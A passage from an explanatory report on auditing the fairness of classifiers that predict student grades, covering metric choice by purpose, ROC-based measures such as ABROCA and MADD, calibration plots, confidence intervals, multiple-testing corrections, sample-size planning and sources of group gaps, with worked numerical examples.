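| Gap in false positive rates | 0 | 34.4 points | 42.7 points |
| Gap in precision | 18.9 points | 1.3 points | 7.5 points |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which a model correctly identifies students who pass and students who fail. AdaFair, an algorithm designed for fairness, scored 50% on it, the same as guessing. Together with the zeros, this almost certainly means that it predicted a pass for everyone. Its true positive rate and positive prediction rate would then be 100% in both groups. By the identity, its precision in each group would equal that group's pass rate, so the 18.9-point gap in precision would be the difference in pass rates.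 Naive Bayes, a simple probability model, had the smallest gap in precision and the largest gaps in positive prediction rate and true positive rate.

Le Quy and colleagues used a single split into training and test data, and one of their other datasets has only 131 students, so the individual figures aren't very reliable. But the pattern matches the identity, and newer work finds it too. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), an adjustment to a model on student data cut the equalized-odds gap by 64%, while one aimed at demographic parity cut the demographic-parity gap by only 9%. The model would seem much easier to fix if only the first result were reported than if only the second were.

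### Choosing by purpose

The strongest argument for each metric applies to a particular use of the prediction.

For an honours section, the true positive rate matters most. If a student could lose a scholarship over a bad grade in the section, precision should come second.

For a support programme, the false positive rate is the most important metric. Infra-marginality is a problem here, because error rates can differ between groups simply because their risk distributions differ. The auditor should therefore check calibration before attributing a gap to the classifier.

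Calibration is the natural choice when staff see the score itself, because an advisor who reads "60%" beside two students' names needs it to mean the same thing for both. Calibration is also a sensible minimum requirement for any classifier, but it is too easy to satisfy to be the only test.

Demographic parity ignores the recorded grade, so it is a poor guide to who needs tutoring. It is useful when the college distrusts its grades or offers something that would help almost anyone, such as a study-skills workshop. In other settings it can have serious drawbacks. For example, on one lending dataset in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a model reached parity by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile.

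Equalized odds suits predictions where either kind of error can hurt students, such as one that decides both who gets tutoring and who may take an advanced course. It is the most demanding choice because it usually requires separate thresholds for each group and sometimes deliberately worse predictions for one group.

Whichever metric comes first, the report should include the others, so that readers can see what the choice cost.

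| Purpose of the prediction | Metric to put first | What the college gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Offer tutoring or advising to flagged students | False positive rate, then the share of flagged students who end below average | Equal rates may require flagging students in one group but not students with the same score in another |
| Invite students to an honours section or other opportunity | True positive rate | Students in one group may be more likely to struggle after accepting a place |
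| Fill places where a poor grade does serious harm | Precision | The classifier may overlook many more successful students in one group |
| Show staff a percentage for each student | Calibration within each group | Error rates will differ when base rates do, and crude scores can pass |
| Decide both support and opportunities | Equalized odds | Equal precision, and often some accuracy |
| Offer something useful to nearly everyone, or work with grades the college distrusts | Demographic parity | Places may go to students who need them less |

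## Comparing predicted scores across all thresholds

Every rate from a confusion matrix depends on the threshold. If a college moves its threshold, the gaps between groups in these rates can change even though the classifier and the students stay the same, so an auditor should also compare the scores themselves.

### How one threshold can hide or create a gap

Here are two invented groups of ten students, ranked by score. In each group, five students earned above-average grades ("yes") and five didn't.

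| Rank | Group A score | Above average? | Group B score | Above average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| 2 | 0.85 | yes | 0.88 | no |
| 3 | 0.78 | yes | 0.81 | yes |
| 4 | 0.71 | no | 0.74 | yes |
| 5 | 0.64 | no | 0.66 | no |
| 6 | 0.58 | yes | 0.57 | yes |
| 7 | 0.47 | no | 0.52 | yes |
| 8 | 0.38 | no | 0.40 | no |
| 9 | 0.31 | yes | 0.28 | no |
| 10 | 0.18 | no | 0.15 | no |

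At a threshold of 0.7, each group gets four positive predictions, three of them correct, so an auditor would find no gap on any metric. Other thresholds give different results.

| Threshold | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
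| 0.35 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

If a flag brings help, group B is worse off at 0.8 and group A is worse off at 0.35.

### Drawing a ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a group's error rates at every threshold. The false positive rate goes on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis.

1. Start with a threshold above 0.92. Nobody gets a positive prediction, so the curve begins at (0, 0).
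2. Lower the threshold to 0.92. One of the five successful students now gets a positive prediction, so the curve moves up by a fifth, to (0, 0.2). The next two students also succeeded, which takes it to (0, 0.6).
3. The students at 0.71 and 0.64 ended below average, so each moves the curve right by a fifth, to (0.4, 0.6).
4. Carry on down the list, moving up for each success and right for each student who ended below average. The curve passes through (0.4, 0.8), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and ends at (1, 1).

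A perfect classifier's curve goes straight up and then straight across, while random guessing follows the diagonal on average.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. Group A's AUC is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen successful student has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who ended below average. Group A has 25 such pairs, and the successful student scores higher in 19 of them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect.

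The AUC gap is the difference between two groups' AUCs. In group B, the successful student also scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, so the gap is zero. The groups' error rates still differ at three of the four thresholds in the table.

### ABROCA

Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, pointed out that when two ROC curves cross, one group's advantage in one region cancels the other's elsewhere. They proposed the Absolute Between-ROC Area (ABROCA), which adds up the distance between the curves whichever is higher:

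ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |TPR_A(x) − TPR_B(x)| dx

Here x is the false positive rate, and TPR_A(x) is the height of group A's curve at x. For the two groups of ten, the integral is a sum of four rectangles.

| False positive rate | Height of A's curve | Height of B's curve | Area between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

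ABROCA is therefore 0.16, although the two AUCs are equal. If the curves never cross, ABROCA equals the size of the AUC gap.

Gardner and colleagues tested ABROCA on five models that predict who will drop out of an online course, using 44 courses and over four million learners. They compared men with women, inferring gender from learners' names. The models' average ABROCA ranged from 0.018 to 0.035. (The paper gives ABROCA's practical range as 0.5 to 1, which is AUC's range. ABROCA can't exceed 0.5 if both curves lie above the diagonal.) The model with the lowest ABROCA had an AUC of only 0.56, so it predicted almost equally poorly for men and women. The most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.715, had a lower ABROCA than three of the other four, so accuracy and fairness didn't always conflict.

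In one business course, the curves for men and women crossed four times. They were close together at high thresholds and clearly separated at lower ones. An auditor who knows which thresholds a college might use can limit the area calculation to those thresholds.

### What ranking within a group leaves out

ABROCA covers all thresholds, but it compares the groups' true positive rates at equal false positive rates, not at equal thresholds, as the formula in *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (2024) shows. The two groups may reach the same false positive rate at different thresholds.

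Suppose a classifier halves every score in group A. The students stay in the same order, so the ROC curve and AUC don't change, and the ABROCA between the original and halved scores is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now flags all ten students in the group.

A milder version of this probably explains much of the gap in the worked example. Lee and Kizilcec's adjusted thresholds give a second point on each group's curve.

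| Group | Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 0.50 | 25% | 65% |
| URM | 0.46 | 30% | 76% |
| Non-URM | 0.59 | 35% | 76% |
| Non-URM | 0.50 | 53% | 85% |

At the shared threshold of 0.50, the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates both differ widely. Where their true positive rates match, their false positive rates differ by only five percentage points, or about six URM students. The shared threshold falls at a different place on each group's curve, but the model seems to rank students about equally well in both groups, at least in this part of the curve, so ABROCA could be small here.

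Anderson and colleagues found a mismatch between AUC and error differences in their graduation models. Among the larger groups, AUC was lowest for Asian students (0.74–0.77), who did not differ significantly from other students in false positives or false negatives. White students had a higher AUC (0.80–0.81) but were more often false positives than other students, by 2.9 to 4.3 percentage points.

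One remedy is the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, which *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) defines as the chance that a successful student from one group scores higher than an unsuccessful student from the other. Successful students in the halved group outscore unsuccessful students in the original group in only 28% of pairs, compared with 92% when the groups are swapped.

### MADD

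The Model Absolute Density Distance (MADD) compares the groups' scores without using outcomes at all. Verger, Lallé and colleagues, in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, proposed it to measure how a model treats groups separately from how well it predicts. To calculate it, an auditor divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal bins, finds the share of each group's scores in each bin, and adds up the absolute differences:

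MADD = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|

Here a₁ is the share of group A in the first bin, b₁ is the share of group B, and so on. MADD is 0 if the two distributions match and 2 if no bin contains students from both groups. Half of MADD is the share of one group that would have to change bins for the distributions to match. For group A and its halved copy, MADD is 1.2 with bins 0.25 wide, so it detects the shift that ABROCA missed.

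The width of the bins, called the bandwidth, can change the result greatly. For the original groups A and B, MADD is 0.2 with bins 0.25 wide, 0.6 at a width of 0.1, 1.2 at 0.05 and 2 at 0.01. With very narrow bins, small groups look completely different only because no two students have the same score.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric* shows that the best width shrinks as the groups grow. For groups of n₀ and n₁ students, it is on the order of ((√n₀ + √n₁) / √(n₀n₁))^(2/3), which is 0.074 for two groups of 10,000 and about 0.2 for the worked example. The accompanying software, maddlib, tries many widths and looks for a range over which MADD barely changes.

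MADD resembles demographic parity because both ignore the recorded grade. At any threshold on the edge of a bin, the gap in positive prediction rates can't be more than half of MADD. If 0.5 is a bin edge, the worked example's gap of 28.1 points therefore implies a MADD of at least 0.56. Even a classifier that predicted every grade correctly would have a MADD of 0.27, because the base rates differ by 13.6 points.

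A model can be similarly accurate for two groups and still give them very different scores, as Verger and colleagues found with data from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. In one course, a logistic regression had an ABROCA of only 0.03 between less deprived and more deprived students, but a MADD of 1.85, so their scores hardly overlapped. MADD has no sign, so the auditor can learn only from the histograms that the less deprived students had the lower average score. A low MADD can also mislead. A naive Bayes model had the lowest MADD for gender in both courses studied, but its accuracy was 62%, below the researchers' 70% baseline.

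### Calibration plots by group

A calibration plot shows whether a score means the same thing in each group. The auditor sorts each group's students into bins by score, then plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its students who earned above-average grades on the vertical axis. Each group gets its own line. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes calibration within groups as the counterpart, for scores with many values, of requiring that positive predictions and flags each be equally reliable across groups.

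Here are the points for two invented groups.

| Average score in the bin | Group C: share who did well | Group D: share who did well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 92% |

Group C's points lie on the diagonal, so its scores match its actual success rates. Group D's points lie above it, so the model underestimates these students. A student in group D who scores 0.5 is as likely to succeed as one in group C who scores 0.62, so a shared threshold holds group D to a higher standard. If flagged students get help, group D gets more than its share. A line flatter than the diagonal means the scores are too extreme, with low scorers doing better than predicted and high scorers worse.

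In the worked example, the URM students who scored between 0.46 and 0.50 did much better than predicted, so their point on the plot would be about 27 percentage points above the diagonal. But there are only about 22 of them, so the plot should show the number of students beside each point. For small groups, it helps to use fewer bins, with equal numbers of students in each.

Scores calibrated for one set of groups may still be miscalibrated for others. McConvey and colleagues calibrated their scores separately for domestic and international students, using a quarter of the records, which they had set aside for this. Within each of those groups, women's scores could still be too high and men's too low, so an auditor would need another plot to check calibration by gender.

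### The Philippine audit

Švábenský, Verger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in Models for Predicting Academic Performance of Filipino Students*, used several of these tools in the Manila audit that grouped students by region. They turned 48.7 million log records of students' activity on the course website into 27 features, such as the number of files a student had opened. The best of their five models, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.75. They also reported the weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the two results weighted by class size. Their positive class is a below-average grade, but swapping the classes doesn't change any of the three metrics.

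| Region | Students | AUC | Weighted F1 | MADD, compared with all other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Capital Region | 4,816 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Rest of Luzon | 580 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Mindanao | 138 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Visayas | 131 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Abroad | 49 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Švábenský and colleagues concluded that the models were not unfair to any region. The evidence is fairly good for the two largest groups, where a MADD of 0.14 or 0.17 limits the gap in positive predictions to at most seven to nine points. The evidence is weaker for the other groups. Švábenský and colleagues argue that the MADD values are much closer to 0 than to 2, but a MADD of 0.55 could accompany a gap as large as the one in the worked example. However, MADD rises as the groups get smaller, which is what chance would produce.

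None of the three metrics measures how many struggling students the model misses in each region. In the earlier invented example, a classifier missed 50% of one group's struggling students and 20% of the other's, yet the weighted F1 scores were 0.73 and 0.74, and MADD could be as low as 0.48. That disparity could therefore pass the standard applied to the students abroad. The metrics also can't show whether a given score means the same thing in Visayas as in Manila, or whether the model harms students with poor internet connections, who are spread across all the regions.

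### What each tool adds

*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) evaluates early-warning models with threshold-free metrics, threshold-based metrics and calibration together, because no single metric is enough. A fairness audit can evaluate each student group the same way, starting with the calibration plot if staff will see the scores.

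| Tool | What it adds to the metrics at one threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AUC gap | Whether the model ranks students equally well in each group | Differences cancel when the curves cross |
| ABROCA | Differences that the AUC gap cancels out | It misses scores that are too low for a whole group, and Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, show that chance inflates it in small samples |
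| MADD | Differences in scores anywhere in the range, without relying on recorded grades | It can't distinguish a biased model from a real difference in achievement |
| Calibration plot by group | Whether the same score means the same chance of success | It needs many students in each bin and treats the recorded grades as correct |

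## Testing whether a gap could be chance

A group's error rate in the test set would differ slightly with another term's students, even with the same classifier. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. Sampling error matters even when the test set includes everyone who took the course last spring, because the college wants to know how the classifier will treat next year's students.

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of successful students in every group in the long run. In a group with 600 successful students, the measured rate will usually fall within about three points of 80%. With 40, it can easily be 12 points off. With ten, the classifier might well identify six of them or all ten. Halving the typical error takes four times as many students, so the small groups that an audit is often meant to protect have the least certain rates.

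### Gaps from a classifier with no bias

Choi and colleagues measured how large a gap chance alone can produce. They simulated 1,000 students with known outcomes, then created predictions by flipping each outcome with the same probability in both groups, so the simulated classifier treated the groups identically. They varied the smaller group from 10 to 400 students and ran each combination of settings 100 times.

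With 30% positive outcomes, a 10% error rate and a smaller group of 10, the middle 90% of the gaps in false positive rates was between −0.115 and 0.188. A group of 10 has seven students with negative outcomes, so its false positive rate can only be 0%, 14%, 29% and so on. The lower limit fits a run with no errors among those seven, and the upper limit fits two errors. An auditor who saw only one run could have reported bias against either group.

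AUC gaps varied even more. When only one of the 10 students had a positive outcome and the classifier's overall AUC was 0.6, the gaps ranged from −0.561 to 0.404. At an overall AUC of 0.9, they ranged from −0.339 to 0.121. The second range is lopsided because an AUC of 0.9 can fall much further than it can rise, so a small group is more likely to look badly served than well served.

Choi and colleagues then analysed 3,630 real student records using a model that predicted who would graduate. Among students who dropped out, it wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of women and 61.6% of men. The gap was 6.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.8 to 15.3. If an auditor repeated the analysis on many new samples of students, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a gap of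 15 points.

That interval is wide for a dataset of 3,630 because its width depends on the denominator of the rate, not the size of the full dataset. The model was tested on 30% of the records, and only about 425 of those students had dropped out.

### Calculating an interval by hand

Choi and colleagues recommend Newcombe's hybrid score method for gaps between two proportions. If a classifier correctly identifies 26 of 40 successful students in one group (65%) and 510 of 600 in another (85%), the gap is 20 points.

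Start with an interval for each group's rate. For k students recognised out of n, the 95% interval is

(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

1. For the small group, the middle is 27.92 / 43.84 = 0.637, and the margin is 1.96 × √(9.1 + 0.96) / 43.84 = 0.142. The interval runs from 0.495 to 0.779.
2. For the large group, the middle is 511.92 / 603.84 = 0.848 and the margin is 0.029. The interval runs from 0.819 to 0.876.
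3. The smallest plausible gap has the large group's rate near its lower limit and the small group's near its upper limit. The distances from the measured rates are 0.85 − 0.819 = 0.031 and 0.779 − 0.65 = 0.129. Combine them as √(0.031² + 0.129²) = 0.132, and subtract this from the gap to get 0.068.
4. For the largest plausible gap, use the opposite limits. The distances are 0.876 − 0.85 = 0.026 and 0.65 − 0.495 = 0.155, which combine to 0.157. Add this to the gap to get 0.357.

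The gap is therefore 20 points, with an interval of about 7 to 36. It is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the group of 40, so even with a million students in the other group, the interval would run from about 7 to 35.

The more familiar textbook formula, the Wald interval, is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, found that with 10 people in each group, its 95% intervals mostly contained the true difference only 92–94% of the time. The Wald interval generally needs about 100 people in each group to perform as intended, whereas Newcombe's method is acceptable from about 40. A true positive rate is calculated only from students who succeeded, so reaching 40 may require a group of 70 or more.

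### Bootstrapping an AUC gap

An AUC isn't a proportion of students, so Newcombe's method doesn't apply. The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the test set.

1. From each group's test records, draw as many records as the group has, at random and with replacement. Some students will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate each group's AUC on the drawn records, and subtract one from the other.
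3. Repeat this thousands of times. Choi and colleagues used 10,000 rounds.
4. Sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the limits of a simple 95% interval.

If the sorted bootstrap results are lopsided, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version moves the two cut-off points to compensate. Most statistical software can do this. The classifier stays fixed, so the interval doesn't include the variation that retraining would add.

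For the graduation model, Choi and colleagues report an AUC gap of 0.032, with an interval of −0.004 to 0.069. But they drew resamples of 3,630 records, the size of the whole dataset, from a test set of only about 1,090. Resamples the size of the test set would have made the interval nearly twice as wide.

When students can appear in more than one row, as they do in the worked example if they took two of its courses, an auditor should also sample students rather than rows. If the classifier gets one of a student's rows wrong, it is more likely to get the others wrong too, so treating the rows as separate people makes the interval too narrow.

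The bootstrap can't produce an error that the sample doesn't contain. McConvey and colleagues used it on the Ontario data with 5,000 rounds. One adjusted version of their classifier correctly identified all 18 successful students of unknown gender, so the bootstrap interval for that rate ran from 100% to 100%. The formula for a single rate gives 82% to 100%, which is more believable for 18 people.

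### Testing ABROCA

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, is never negative, so random variation in the curves pushes it up. This means that checking whether its confidence interval includes zero can't show whether a gap is due to chance. Borchers and Baker simulated two groups of equal size, both with a true AUC of 0.8, 1,000 times at each sample size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test records, 0.04 with 500, and 0.03 with 1,000. At 100 records, even the lower end of the 95% range was 0.03, so an auditor checking whether the range included zero would wrongly conclude that the classifier was biased. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the records.

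Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposed a randomisation test instead.

1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the students, so that group membership has nothing to do with scores or outcomes, and calculate ABROCA again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a higher ABROCA than the real one. This is the p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least this large if there were no real difference.

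If base rates differ between the groups, it is probably better to shuffle successful students and other students separately, so that each group keeps its own base rate.

The test avoids false alarms but misses many real differences. With 1,000 test records, its statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) reached the customary 80% only for AUC differences of 0.1 or more, which is the difference between a fairly good model and a mediocre one. For a difference of 0.05, the test often needed well over 2,000 records to reach that power. These figures are for groups of equal size with balanced outcomes. With a 90/10 split in either, power stayed low even at 2,000 records, and Borchers notes that test sets in higher education research rarely exceed that size.

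### Why "no significant gap" does not show fairness

Suppose the classifier's true rates of correctly predicting success are 85% for a group with 600 successful students and 75% for a group with 40. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this ten-point gap only about 30% of the time. Testing fewer students would make the audit even more likely to miss it.

Choi and colleagues recommend confidence intervals over p-values largely because a p-value of 0.3 is easy to misread as evidence of equal treatment, whereas an interval from −3 to 15 points shows the uncertainty. They knew of no algorithmic bias audits that reported confidence intervals, although McConvey and colleagues published one two months later.

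Some statistical methods have the same weakness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if zero lies inside the confidence intervals for its gaps, and very small groups pass that check most easily.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses equivalence testing, which requires evidence that a gap is small instead of assuming there is no gap until the data show one. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance, and the model passes only if the whole interval for the gap lies within it. This also avoids a problem with ordinary tests, which flag gaps too small to matter in very large datasets. The examples below apply the method to some of the gaps in this report, with a tolerance of 10 points chosen only for illustration. The intervals for the worked example use group sizes estimated from Lee and Kizilcec's published rates and treat each row as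 a separate student, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval | Result with a 10-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, true positive rate, non-URM above URM | 20 points | 12 to 29 | Exceeds the tolerance |
| Worked example, false positive rate, non-URM above URM | 28 points | 18 to 37 | Exceeds the tolerance |
| Worked example, true positive rate, women above men | 10.5 points | 5 to 16 | Unresolved |
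| Worked example, false positive rate, women above men | 9 points | −1 to 18 | Unresolved |
| Choi and colleagues, false positive rate, women above men | 6 points | −3 to 15 | Unresolved |
| Ontario college, true positive rate, women above men | 5.5 points | 5 to 6 | Within the tolerance |

An ordinary significance test would have cleared the fourth and fifth rows and flagged the last one. The racial gaps in the worked example are very unlikely to be chance. The finding that its classifier misses struggling women more often than struggling men is shakier, because the interval just includes zero. (A formal equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, so the 95% intervals here are slightly stricter.)

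### Testing many groups at once

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real gap. Berkeley's eight categories give seven comparisons with White students, and Choi and colleagues sensibly advise checking at least two metrics, which makes 14 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) includes a simulation with 26 groups, where one independent test per group would raise that chance to 74%.

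The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 14 tests, a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends the correction only for groups that don't overlap. But the guarantee also holds for overlapping groups, such as Black students and Black women, though the correction is then stricter than it needs to be.

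Strictness is a serious drawback because tests on small groups already have little power. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its limit and flags that group and every group before it in the list. The following example applies the procedure to an invented audit of six groups.

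| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.017 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.033 | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.042 | No |
| 6 | 0.550 | 0.050 | No |

The auditor would flag four groups without a correction and only one with Bonferroni. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) proved that the procedure controls the false discovery rate in large samples when groups don't overlap, or when they overlap and the metric is binary, such as whether each prediction was right. They test whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, not whether it differs from zero.

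If a flag leads only to a closer look at the data, a college might reasonably accept a false discovery rate of 10% or 20%, because a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, while a missed gap can affect students for years.

### Setting a tolerance and a sample size beforehand

The auditor should fix the tolerable gap, along with the label and the groups, before seeing any results. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting with the unfairness of the institution's practice before it had the model. For example, a college that used to rely on instructors' referrals could work out how often they missed struggling students in each group. Borchers would also consider the cost of the intervention and how much harm a wrong prediction does, so the tolerance could be wider for tutoring emails than for course placement.

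With a tolerance in hand, the auditor can estimate how many test records the audit needs. Singh and colleagues' formula, for 80% power at the 5% level, is

n = 7.85 × (v₁/s₁ + v₂/s₂) / (g − t)²

Here g is the gap the auditor expects, t is the tolerance, and s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' shares of the test set. The variance v of a true positive rate r is r(1 − r) divided by the group's base rate, because the rate is calculated only from students who succeeded. For a false positive rate, the divisor is one minus the base rate. The following figures assume groups like those in the worked example, with 23% of students in the smaller group and base rates of 56% and 70%.

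| Metric | Assumed true rates | Tolerance | Test records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 65% and 85% | 5 points | 700 |
| True positive rate | 75% and 85% | None | 1,300 |
| True positive rate | 75% and 85% | 5 points | 5,300 |
| False positive rate | 40% and 50% | None | 2,700 |

The worked example has about 1,180 test rows, which is enough to detect a very large gap in true positive rates but not to detect a ten-point gap reliably. Audits of classifiers used for support programmes need larger samples because they depend on the false positive rate. That rate is calculated only from students who end below average, and there are fewer of them than students who end above.

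These sample sizes are for proving that a gap exceeds the tolerance. Singh and colleagues note that a developer auditing its own model might prefer to reverse the test and try to prove that the gap is acceptable. If both groups' true positive rates were really 85%, proving that the gap is under 10 points would take about 1,050 records by the usual equivalence formula, and proving that it is under five points would take about 4,200.

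An outside auditor who pays for each record can save money by sampling more from the group whose metric varies more. In the third row of the table, the cheapest mix needs about 3,200 records, 58% of them from the smaller group. This doesn't help a college that already has everyone's records but has too few students in the smaller group. It can only add records from more terms or courses, or pool its data with other colleges that use the same classifier.

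### Groups that are too small to test

Some groups will always be too small for a test to detect moderate gaps. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how extreme a small group's results must be for a gap in positive predictions to be statistically significant. If the classifier flags 30% of all students, it must flag at least six members of a group of 10 for the gap to be significant. If it flags half of all students, the minimum is nine. If it flags 90%, no group smaller than 35 can show a significant disadvantage, even when every member is flagged.

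For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method. It starts with an assumption about the rates (by default, that all combinations are equally likely) and updates it with the group's counts. The auditor then draws thousands of plausible pairs of rates from the updated distribution and reports the middle 95% of the gaps between them. The method doesn't rely on large-sample approximations, and a college can build last year's results into the starting assumption. But with very few students, the answer depends heavily on that assumption.

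The unknown-gender group in the Ontario data is a borderline case. The classifier recognised 12 of its 18 successful students. Newcombe's method gives an interval of 4 to 44 points for the gap between this group and men, though it is only a rough guide at this size. If the classifier had recognised one more of these students, the interval would have reached zero.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a group as unresolved and reporting its raw gap, confidence interval, number of students and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. If an auditor suspects harm in a group that is too small to test, the paper recommends examining other evidence, such as which features the classifier uses, how they relate to group membership, and what staff do with the predictions. At the Ontario college, for example, an auditor could read the records of the six wrongly flagged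 students.

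## Finding where a gap comes from

If a gap is too large to be chance, the auditor can look for its source by changing one thing at a time and recalculating the gap. The first thing to check is the label, because biased grades can create or hide a gap. After that, there are five common sources to check.

| Possible source | Check | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Different base rates | Drop students at random until the groups' base rates match, then retrain | The gap shrinks |
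| Too few training examples | Retrain with more and fewer of the group's students, keeping the total the same | The group's AUC rises with its numbers |
| A feature that means different things in different groups | Compare success rates among students with the same value of the feature | The rates differ between groups |
| Missing data | Count blanks and deleted rows by group, and compare error rates for complete and incomplete records | The gap is mostly among incomplete records |
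| Change between training and test years | Retrain on a random mix of all terms | The gap shrinks |

Three of these checks require retraining the model. A college that bought a closed product can do only the third and fourth, unless it trains a substitute on its own records, and the substitute may not have the same flaws.

### Different base rates

In the worked example, about half of the demographic parity gap would remain even if every prediction were correct, because the groups have different base rates. Gaps in error rates are harder to attribute, because base rates affect them only through what the model learns.

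In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a US survey of more than 20,000 students at 940 high schools to predict who would score in the top half on a ninth-grade maths test. Their random forest did not use race as a feature. Among White and Asian students, 57% reached the top half, compared with 38% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students. Of the students who scored in the bottom half, the model wrongly predicted a top-half score for 30.4% of White and Asian students and 17.6% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students. Of those who scored in the top half, it wrongly predicted a bottom-half score for 20.9% and 37.1%, respectively.

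The researchers then removed low-scoring Black, Hispanic and Native American students until the base rates matched, and trained a new model. The gap in false positive rates fell from 12.8 points to 9.7, and the gap in wrongly flagged students fell from 16.2 points to 11.4. Different base rates therefore explained roughly a quarter of the first gap and 30% of the second.

The retraining is essential because each error rate is calculated among students with the same outcome. Randomly deleting struggling students from the test set would therefore not change these rates, apart from noise.

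Groups with matched base rates can still differ in other ways. For example, the successful students in one group may have lower earlier grades, which puts more of them near the threshold. An auditor can test for this by reweighting students to match on earlier grades, as Pfohl and colleagues suggest.

### Too few training examples

A model trained mostly on one group may learn patterns that fit the other group badly. In the worked example, if the URM share was about the same in the training data as in the test data, the model learned from roughly 980 URM rows. That isn't a tiny number, but the rows are spread over six courses.

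Adding more students from the smaller group to the training data, the obvious remedy, can change the kind of errors a model makes with little effect on its accuracy. Jeong and colleagues trained models on eleven racial mixtures, with the share of Black, Hispanic or Native American students ranging from 0% to 100% and the total number of students held constant. As that share rose, the false positive rate (the share of unsuccessful students predicted to succeed) fell from about 40% to 10% in both groups, while the share of successful students wrongly flagged rose from about 20% to 50%. Each group's accuracy changed by no more than five points.

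The gaps never closed, but they were smallest when the training set included only White and Asian students. Jeong and colleagues explain this by comparing ROC curves, which almost coincided for all eleven models. The models ranked students in nearly the same order, and the racial mix of the training set mainly changed how high the scores were. A training set with a higher base rate produces higher scores. If the two groups differed only in their base rates, a student who scored 0.50 on a model trained on the lower-scoring group would score about 0.68 on a model trained on the higher-scoring group.

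Changing the training mixture therefore had much the same effect as moving the threshold. Training only on White and Asian students produced the most lenient model, which suits placing students in advanced maths, the use Jeong and colleagues had in mind. But a support programme that used this model would miss about 40% of struggling students. A college can make its model more lenient or stricter by moving the threshold directly, and keep all its training data.

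The auditor should judge the effect of extra examples by the group's AUC, because a shift in the scores alone can improve error rates.

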